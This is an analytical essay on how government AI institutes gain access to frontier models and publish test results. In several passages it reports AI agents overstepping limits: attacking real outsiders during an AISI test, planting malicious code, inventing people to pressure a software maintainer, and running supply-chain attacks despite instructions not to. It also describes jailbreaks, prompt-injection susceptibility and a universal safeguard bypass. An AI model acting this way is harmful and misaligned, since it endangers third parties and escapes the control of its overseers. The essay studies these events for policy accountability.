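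The exemption is weaker for findings that the government produces itself. Suppose a report states that a model completed 12 of 50 hacking tasks, which the testers discovered, and that its safeguard checks every third message, which the developer told them. Courts have generally not treated an agency's own findings as "obtained from a person" unless they reveal information the company supplied. The score would therefore be hard to withhold on commercial grounds, though officials could still withhold it if it was properly classified.

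Britain's Freedom of Information Act makes a similar distinction:

- **Confidential information (section 41):** a department can withhold what it obtained from someone else if disclosure would be a breach of confidence that the other party could take to court.
- **Commercial interests (section 43):** it can withhold trade secrets, or information likely to harm a company's commercial interests, unless the public interest favours disclosure.
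- **National security (section 24):** it can withhold what it needs to in order to protect national security, again subject to the public interest.
- **Security bodies (section 23):** it can withhold anything that GCHQ or certain other agencies supplied, or that relates to them, however harmless it is.

Section 23 could matter a lot for AISI, which often works with the National Cyber Security Centre, a part of GCHQ. But these exemptions only let the government refuse a request. They don't stop AISI from choosing to publish a result, although the law on breach of confidence and the Official Secrets Act might.

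Nobody seems to have obtained a testing agreement through an information request in either country, so it is unclear how officials or courts would apply the exemptions to such an agreement. Questions in Parliament have revealed little. When an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on this because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aimed to publish results "where possible". In *Grok* (Narayan, 2026), he gave much the same answer to a question about what the government held on AISI's assessment of xAI's chatbot, and did not confirm that AISI had assessed it.

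Ministers are more open about access when it reflects well on Britain. In June 2026 one told the House of Lords that AISI was among a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such selective disclosure, like a company's silence, means that when AISI publishes nothing about a model, readers can't tell whether it never got access, found nothing, or found something it couldn't reveal.

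### Legal powers and open weights

Unlike AISI, the European Commission can compel developers to give it access to their models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. Under Article 91, it can demand a developer's documents. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

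The power to test a model doesn't oblige the office to publish the results. Article 78 requires officials and the experts they appoint to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, as well as public and national security. A poor safety score isn't obviously a trade secret, but the office might still withhold it while building a case against the company. The powers are new, and no evaluation under Article 92 appears to be public yet.

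The Act also mostly covers models already put on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before that. The office therefore has a strong power to examine released models but probably can't demand access to one that its developer is still testing. AISI's voluntary access, when it works, can be better in this respect.

An institute needs no permission to test an open-weight model, so it has made no promise of secrecy to the developer. However, it can usually start only after the model is released.

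| | Closed model, Britain and the US | Closed model, EU | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer refuse a test? | Yes | Only at the risk of a fine, once the model is on the EU market | No |
| Can testers see it before release? | If the developer agrees | Usually only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees |
| What limits publication? | Unpublished agreements, secrecy law and ministers | Article 78 and any continuing investigation | Mainly security |

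### The autumn of 2026

The American government's intervention tested voluntary access. In June 2026, it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after officials learned of a way around their safeguards. Anthropic took its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of Financial Times reporting.

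On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of American organisations. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic didn't submit the model to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some press reports called it the first time any major model had been withheld from the institute, but that is hard to reconcile with what MPs found in 2024. Anthropic gave no reason. That month it gave the EU's cybersecurity agency an older model, Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

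AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, addressed the refusal when he wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI was talking to Anthropic and other companies daily and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes his argument that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". This was a fair point about Astra, but it also showed that AISI had only those relationships to rely on when a company refused access.

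Byrne had trouble getting access to AISI himself. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), he complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request, then offered a date when MPs would be away. This was a poor way for AISI to treat people whose support it would need in a dispute with a company or a foreign government.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. The official said the US made the request "because they're American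 companies", and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

The security argument has some merit, because if a new model can find weaknesses in government networks, it makes sense to repair them before more people have the model. But the argument is less persuasive as a reason to exclude AISI, which had already handled the original Mythos before its release. In *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, Donelan also says that the UK and US agreed in 2024 to share access to models.

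A short American review needn't stop AISI from testing a model. If a company finishes a model six weeks before release and the American review takes four, AISI still has two weeks for its own tests, but a six-week review would leave it no time. The review could be slow if the American testing centre had to do it, because the centre's budget is small. AISI could still test a public version afterwards if there were one, but Anthropic never released Mythos 5.1 to the general public.

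The White House dropped the request after lobbying by Narayan, according to an 11 October Telegraph report repeated in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and President Trump's representatives didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI had lacked Mythos 5.1 for 40 days by then, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic has provided it since.

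Anthropic probably withheld the model because Washington asked it to. Some British officials suspected this before Politico's report, and Anthropic said it was coordinating wider access with the US government. LBC presented the link as fact, whereas Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have complied. The White House made a request rather than an order, but Anthropic had just had to withdraw its best models, so it had good reason to comply.

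### Would a British law have helped?

The obvious remedy is to give AISI the power to demand models. When an MP asked about this in 2025, Clark made no commitment and restated the government's view that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter sent three weeks before the White House request became public, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

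A legal power to require testing would help against a company that wanted to sell untested models in Britain. Parliament could copy Nebraska's tractor law and make an official test a condition of sale. But Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so it could have ignored such a law. And if the US government had banned the export, Anthropic would have had to break one country's law to obey the other's. Britain would have needed the White House's cooperation even with such a law.

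### Does an institute soften its reports to keep its access?

An institute that relies on a company's goodwill for access to its models has a reason to soften its reports, even if the company makes no threat. Suppose a candid report is worth 10 to the public and a softened one is worth 7. The institute expects to test six more of the company's models, and each test is worth 5, for a total of 30. Softening the report loses 3, so it looks worthwhile if candour would raise the chance of losing all six tests by more than 10 percentage points.

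But the calculation leaves out the institute's reputation. If readers suspect that it softens reports, they will trust all of them less, including the favourable ones that companies like to quote. A company that ends access also loses free testing by specialists. It looks as if it has something to hide, as Anthropic did when its refusal made the news within about a week.

There is no documented case of AISI changing a finding to please a developer. The closest evidence is from 2024, when it published test results without naming the models or companies, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Leaving out the names made the results less useful to customers and less embarrassing to the companies. The companies may have made this a condition of access, but AISI may also have worried that readers would treat early, crude tests as a ranking.

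There is better evidence that AISI is willing to publish unwelcome results. About four weeks before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 had targeted real software developers during an AISI test (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). The incident also exposed weaknesses in AISI's own precautions. The timing is the only evidence that Anthropic withheld the later model in retaliation. Anthropic withheld it from everyone outside the United States, so a grudge against AISI isn't needed to explain the decision.

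Outsiders would probably find it hard to tell whether an institute had softened its findings, because it can do so without writing anything false. It could test a different risk, merge several companies' results into an average, or publish after a newer model has replaced the one it tested. Outsiders could look for this by repeating AISI's tests on released models and checking whether it had left out the worst results. Comparing the tone of its reports on open-weight and closed models would be less conclusive, because safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove, which could explain harsher reports.

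The government could reduce the suspicion without a new law. It could publish the review terms of its agreements, with the technical details removed, and give companies a fixed number of days to comment on a draft. It could also name the developers that refuse access, as MPs asked in 2024. A company that refused access to avoid a bad report would then face the embarrassment of being named.

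## What government institutes have published about commercial models

AISI published nearly 100 blog posts between February 2024 and October 2026, but only nine have a title or summary that names a commercial model it had tested. None of those nine names a model from Google, Meta or xAI. Other posts name models further down, so this doesn't prove that AISI avoids naming those companies' models.

Whether an institute's report was new to the public depends on what the developer had already published. Sometimes the developer had already announced the finding, or had published the institute's result and credited the institute. In other cases only the institute published the finding, or it published the finding without naming the model.

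### The first joint reports

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024 and said that the British and American institutes had tested it. On 19 November, the two institutes published their joint report, which compared the model with older ones on biology, hacking and software tasks. The American team had also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Most of them worked, which Anthropic's announcement had not mentioned.

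OpenAI's system card for o1, dated 5 December 2024, disclosed that both institutes had tested a version of the model, but it did not include their results. The institutes published them on 18 December. OpenAI's o1 solved 45 per cent of the 40 hacking challenges set by the American team, and the best older model solved 35 per cent, a difference of only four challenges. However, o1 also solved three cryptography problems that none of the older models could.

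Both reports therefore disclosed something the developer had left out, but neither was very embarrassing. Known jailbreaks worked on other companies' models too, and a higher hacking score is partly good publicity because it suggests the product is more capable. The reports also appeared after the models were on sale, too late for anyone to use them to argue for a delay.

### Results without names

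AISI did not name the models in its first results, published in May 2024, and it largely kept them anonymous in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The report drew on two years of research on more than 30 systems. It found that success rates on AISI's self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

AISI's experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months apart from it. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this as a rise from minutes to several hours. This was the most useful result for a customer, such as a bank choosing between two chatbots, but the summary gives the ratio without naming the models. AISI explained that it wanted to show general trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

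There are reasonable arguments for not naming the models in published results. Attackers could use a list of the weakest safeguards to choose a target, and a legislator can act on the trend without knowing the names. But outsiders can't compare an anonymous result with a system card, so they can't tell whether the developer withheld anything.

### Flaws that developers announced after fixing them

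In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that the government institutes had found in their products. The American centre had discovered two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take over the user's session, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI wrote that it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic wrote that the institutes had found a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any forbidden request, and that it had restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

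AISI published its own account of this work on 13 September, at about the same time as the companies published theirs. The companies named the institutes and admitted that their own safeguards had failed, so these are real disclosures. They are also the easiest kind for a company to make, because reporting a flaw it has already fixed lets it show how quickly it responds.

### Confirming what developers had said

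AISI's April 2026 report on Mythos confirmed the danger that Anthropic had cited as its reason for withholding the model. AISI found continued improvement on small hacking challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Confirmation from a government institute was useful because a company's claim that its product is too dangerous to sell also advertises the product.

AISI's next report let readers compare models from different companies. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that AISI had tested, passed 68.6 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed 48.6 per cent. The gap between the top two scores could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete AISI's 32-step attack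 on a corporate network, succeeding in two of ten attempts. If OpenAI or Anthropic had published these results, readers would have suspected the company of choosing tasks that suited its own model.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) reports on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network so far, which imitates that of a fictional company doing sensitive research. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI spent five months designing it with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The designers planted a route to the target in AISI's earlier simulations, but not in this one. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, gave the models the objective and left them to work out how to achieve it.

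Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it finished (an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth), and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a success as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median time fell from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

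Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that a model always succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 12 successes in a row is:

p¹²

At a success rate of 78 per cent, this is still about 5 per cent. The simulation was also easier than a real attack in several ways. A configuration error started the models closer to their target than AISI had intended. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, and AISI had turned off some of Windows' protections for technical reasons. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

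OpenAI had already published the main conclusion. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, OpenAI's highest level of danger. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, two weeks before AISI's report. CursDeGuvernare reports that AISI considered its result to support the Critical rating for both models. The public therefore learned from AISI that the rating held up in a test OpenAI hadn't designed.

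### An incident on AISI's own computers

AISI had more to lose when it described a test that had gone wrong. On 4 August 2026, AISI and a private testing company both disclosed that AI agents had tried to attack outsiders during testing, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which AISI set seven models a hacking exercise on two simulated networks, over 122 runs. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. The team stopped the tests within about an hour and then reviewed every run. In ten runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and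 organisations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in a single run:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These shares are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere, because a single agent took most of the actions during one long effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm but admitted that it had sometimes been only narrowly avoided.

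AISI also listed its own mistakes. In some runs, its instructions wrongly suggested that the task had no legitimate solution. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it wasn't monitoring the runs in real time. According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators asked whether the recent incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' tools. That is hard to believe of AISI, which doesn't sell the tools and came out of the episode looking careless. But a public institute can still benefit from alarming news when it asks for a bigger budget, so AISI sensibly planned an outside review by METR.

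The incident happened on AISI's computers, so the developers couldn't have disclosed it unless AISI had told them. OpenAI published its own account, which referred readers to AISI's post. Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents from its own tests a few days earlier and might have been willing to publish this one too. The case is therefore good evidence that AISI will publish a result that embarrasses both a developer and itself, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic would have hidden the incident.

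### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

AISI then tested whether a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, would do the same thing. It gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which previous attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so it could not harm anyone. AISI counted how often Astra left the exercise to carry out a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use.

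OpenAI published the result first. Its system card credited AISI and reported that Astra had done this in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When AISI's instructions more clearly prohibited internet use, the number fell to two in 500. The card also reported that Astra often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply. OpenAI released Astra to the public the same day.

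AISI published its own post, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), 25 days later. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Neither OpenAI nor AISI has publicly explained why Astra's rate was 12 per cent in one account and 29.2 per cent in the other. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so it may have changed the scenarios or how it counted attacks. The difference alone isn't evidence that OpenAI understated the problem.

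In AISI's test, Astra attacked outsiders more than four times as often as Sol. OpenAI's summary of the test gave no rate for Sol, and the card containing that summary opened by describing Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope.

Both claims can be true, because a model can behave better in ordinary work and worse in a frustrating hacking exercise. OpenAI had also replayed about 54,000 internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But someone who read only the system card wouldn't have known that an outside test suggested the opposite. AISI may not have finished testing Sol when the card was published, so OpenAI may have had no figure to include.

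Astra had also scored a perfect 0.0 per cent on an OpenAI test that tempted it to cheat, in conditions much like those that led to the Hugging Face attack. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated that attack, told Transformer that he did not find such a sudden fall encouraging. One worry is that a developer can train a model out of a known failure without fixing related ones. AISI's result fits this worry, because Astra failed a test OpenAI hadn't designed.

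Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, which is the main reason to doubt AISI's result. If it attacked only when it was sure that nobody could be hurt, the test is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real situation. However, models in earlier incidents had wrongly claimed that real systems were simulated and then attacked them, so Astra's suspicion doesn't reliably excuse its attacks.

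### Naming Chinese models

The American centre has been most willing to name Chinese open-weight models, which it can test without the developers' agreement. The developers couldn't punish it by withholding the next model, since they publish their models anyway. Anyone who doubted the results could also download the same model and repeat the tests.

In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. AI agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. The centre ran downloaded copies of the models, so its results don't cover any extra filters in DeepSeek's own app.

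About two weeks earlier, DeepSeek's researchers had already acknowledged in a Nature paper that jailbreaks could get dangerous content out of the company's R1 model. But they rated R1's safety as moderate and comparable to that of GPT-4o, an American model released more than a year before. The centre's comparison with newer American models was much less favourable to DeepSeek, which had not published a similar comparison.

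Critics objected, with some justification, that the choice of target was political. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump had told the centre to evaluate Chinese models, including for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The centre then reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading party narratives four times as often as the American models. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the report as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

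Even if the centre chose its target for political reasons, the test could still be fair. The American models faced the same jailbreaks, and a gap of 94 to 8 is too large for the choice of target to explain. Britain has since taken part in similar work. AISI reported that in July 2026 it and the American centre jointly found that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, trailed the leading closed American models on hacking. Finding a foreign model less capable is also a fairly mild criticism by the standards of propaganda.

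But the political choice does distort what the public sees. The centre publishes detailed reports that name Chinese models, while it shares much of what it learns about American models privately with the companies. Someone who compared only the published criticism could easily conclude that American models have few problems.

### Research that needed no permission

AISI's studies of persuasion are the clearest example of work that companies had little reason to do. *Science* published the largest one, which AISI's researchers conducted with academics from Oxford and other universities, on 4 December 2025. Almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models, and the researchers measured how much their opinions changed. The study covered 19 models and more than 700 issues.

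Tailoring AI's arguments to each person, which many people had feared would sway voters, made little difference to how persuasive they were. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and telling it which strategy to use increased its persuasiveness by up to 27 per cent. The most effective strategy was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

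These findings are useful to anyone regulating political advertising, but a chatbot company wouldn't want them in its marketing. A company could also have used them to build a better propaganda tool, although political campaigns would probably have found the same methods by experiment.

AISI's researchers used models that were already available and needed no trade secrets, so no developer could stop the study by refusing access. A university could have done the same research if someone had paid for tens of thousands of participants. The study is therefore a better argument for public funding than for having a government institute.

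Companies have also done some research on the subject. In 2024 Anthropic reported that its best model wrote arguments about as persuasive as those written by people. But its experiment was much smaller and tested single written arguments, not conversations.

AISI has also published results favourable to the companies. In September 2025 it reported on how people in Britain used chatbots to learn about politics. It found that talking to a chatbot improved their political knowledge about as much as searching the internet. OpenAI would have been happy to publish this, but many readers wouldn't have believed it coming from OpenAI. Publishing favourable results also makes AISI's critical ones easier to believe, as it did with the fertiliser tests in Connecticut.

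### How many findings were new

For 13 of these findings, the order of publication is reasonably clear:

| Finding | Institute's report | What the developer had published by then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed models, first results | May 2024 | Impossible to compare | Model not named |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet: known jailbreaks work | November 2024 | That testing took place | Institute only |
| o1: hacking scores | December 2024 | That testing took place | Institute only |
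| ChatGPT Agent: two weaknesses | September 2025 | The flaws and the fix | Developer gave credit |
| Anthropic's safeguards: universal jailbreak | September 2025 | The flaw and the redesign | Developer gave credit |
| DeepSeek: weaker than American models | September 2025 | A milder comparison | Institute only |
| 19 models: persuasion | December 2025 | Smaller studies | Institute only |
| Unnamed models, Trends Report | December 2025 | Impossible to compare | Model not named |
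| Mythos Preview: dangerous hacking ability | April 2026 | The same conclusion | Developer first |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: attacks on outsiders | August 2026 | Nothing about this incident | Institute only |
| GPT-6 Astra: simulated attacks | September 2026 | The result, at a lower rate | Developer gave credit |
| GPT-6 Astra: more attacks than Sol | September 2026 | That Astra was better aligned | Institute only |
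| Astra models: Zero Energy | December 2026 | A Critical rating | Developer first |

Six of the findings appeared only in the institute's publications. Developers published another three and credited the institute, and they had already announced the main conclusion of two more. The institute didn't name the models in the remaining two.

A government institute can publish findings that the developer has not released, but it is harder to show that the developer never would have released them. The persuasion study and the comparison of Astra with Sol are the most likely examples. DeepSeek also had little reason to publish the American comparison, but the centre didn't need its cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI might well have published the two results from 2024 if the institutes had asked them to.

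The total depends on how the findings are divided. The Astra test counts twice, once for the behaviour and once for the comparison with Sol. A stricter reader could also move Zero Energy to the institute's column, because OpenAI hadn't run that test.

The count includes only published findings, so if AISI had found 20 serious flaws and published six, readers couldn't tell that it had found more. The count may also understate AISI's influence, because a developer that expects an institute to publish a result has a good reason to publish it first. OpenAI's early disclosure about Astra could have been motivated by candour, public relations or both.

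### Whether developers changed anything

The clearest changes came in September 2025, when OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic rebuilt part of its safeguards. Both companies credited the institutes. Both changes were to the protections around a product and followed private reports rather than public criticism.

There is no documented case of a developer cancelling or delaying a release because of an institute's finding. OpenAI knew about Astra's simulated attacks and still released it, with filters and monitoring meant to catch such behaviour. The company attributed the new monitoring to its experience of using Astra internally. In August OpenAI also promised to recommend security controls to outside testers. AISI's incident or OpenAI's own attack on Hugging Face may have contributed to that decision, but the company didn't say whether either did.

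Zero Energy came too late to affect the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, which had already been on sale for two weeks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. This is a fair answer about ordinary customers, but a weaker one about someone who steals the model or gets past the safeguards.

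The report had more effect on people outside OpenAI than on the company itself. AISI had shown its findings to the prime minister before he publicly warned about keeping control of AI, and the NCSC told British organisations that security assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. Organisations can protect themselves whether or not OpenAI changes its model, for example by disconnecting a hospital's old server from the internet.

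## How governments restrict their own institutes' findings

Government institutes don't sell AI models, so they have no customers to lose over a bad test result. But the officials above them may keep a result private because it could embarrass a politician or help an enemy. In the United States, reporters have uncovered three such cases since the end of 2024. In Britain, by contrast, a prime minister asked his advisers in November 2026 to publish a warning they had sent him.

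### The report NIST never published

In autumn 2024 NIST helped run a red-teaming exercise, in which invited outsiders attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses. WIRED reported in August 2025 that the participants had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, such as by leaking personal data. One participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the team had written a report on the weaknesses but that it was never published. The post dates this to January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office, but does not state a connection.

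People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the study was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. There is no public evidence that anyone on Trump's team asked for this, so officials may have guessed what the new administration would dislike. They may have guessed wrong, because Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for this kind of testing, although it also told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its guidance on AI risks.

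A former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too, so Trump's return doesn't fully explain the restrictions. NIST also set up an AI safety consortium in 2024, with about 200 partner organisations, and never shared records of its meetings or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Nobody has alleged a political motive for that, and the consortium may not have accomplished much.

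### The halt of June 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported that in May 2026 the White House told the American testing centre, then called CAISI, to take down its announcement of new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI while officials finished an executive order on AI. Hindustan Times also published the report, as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Transformer noted that the Department of Commerce removed the announcement from its website without explanation. The removal hid little because the news was already out.

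Trump signed the order on 2 June. A week later, the newspaper reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government implemented the order. The newspaper's sources were anonymous. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, and said the whole administration was working closely together.

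The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not require the centre to stop publishing. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The agencies would share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The think tank IAPS noted that this left it unclear how much the public would learn about the criteria.

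Security is a plausible reason to pause reports on hacking while new rules are being written, but there was also a struggle over who would control testing. According to the newspaper, some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more influence, and that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, took the centre's side and called for it to get more money and responsibility. One likely reason is that AI companies worried that security officials would delay their launches.

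The official reason for the halt should have expired by the end of the summer. The order's 60 days ended on 1 August, and the White House finalised its testing framework in August. But it had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that several agencies were facing a lawsuit over the secrecy.

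In early November the centre still wasn't publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Former officials also told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared this would let politicians change or tone down findings, while supporters hoped it would bring the centre more prominence and money. No official has announced that the halt is over.

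### What the centre could still publish

The halt did not cover a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which the centre and AISI published on 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. CAISI (2026) reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated corporate attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, using 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task.

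The centre has also reportedly stopped publishing findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship, which it included in its 2025 report on DeepSeek. This suggests that the White House is not simply allowing bad news about China and blocking bad news about American companies. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the commerce secretary why the centre had stopped, since Trump's Action Plan had told it to publish such findings "as appropriate".

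The government also acted on an unpublished finding that June, when it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Five Democratic senators wrote in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) that the government had cited an undisclosed security concern, which it later described as a narrow jailbreak. The centre seems to have tested one of the models a few days earlier, according to Transformer, but its results apparently had little influence.

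The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days of private negotiations. Customers had no way to judge whether the jailbreak justified the shutdown, or whether it could happen again. The senators argued that this uncertainty would push customers towards Chinese models. Even a short public summary that left out the jailbreak method would have helped a hospital or a bank decide whether to rely on the product.

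### The letter Burnham wanted published

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks of AI. AISI published the letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The directors' main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement. They wrote that this "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were highly uncertain about whether AI would outpace human control, but firmer that today's safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence these will be adequate for much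 more capable systems. They also wrote that no known method can fully ensure that models always act as their developers intend, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German summary.

AISI's measurements give some support to the worry about speed. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI first found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the doubling time had fallen to under five months. That raises the growth in task length from about 2.8 times a year to more than five times. This is evidence of rapid progress in hacking, but it doesn't show that AI can improve itself without people.

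AISI published the letter because Burnham asked it to, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The letter suited him politically. On the day it came out, he told MPs that humans must keep control of AI and that he wanted the G20 countries to agree on safety principles during Britain's 2027 presidency. A letter warning that his policies were inadequate would have been much less useful to him.

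No law required Burnham to publish the letter. He could have treated it as private advice, and officials could probably have refused a request for it, because Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information about the making of government policy. The public would then have had to rely on his account of the letter, or would not have known that it existed.

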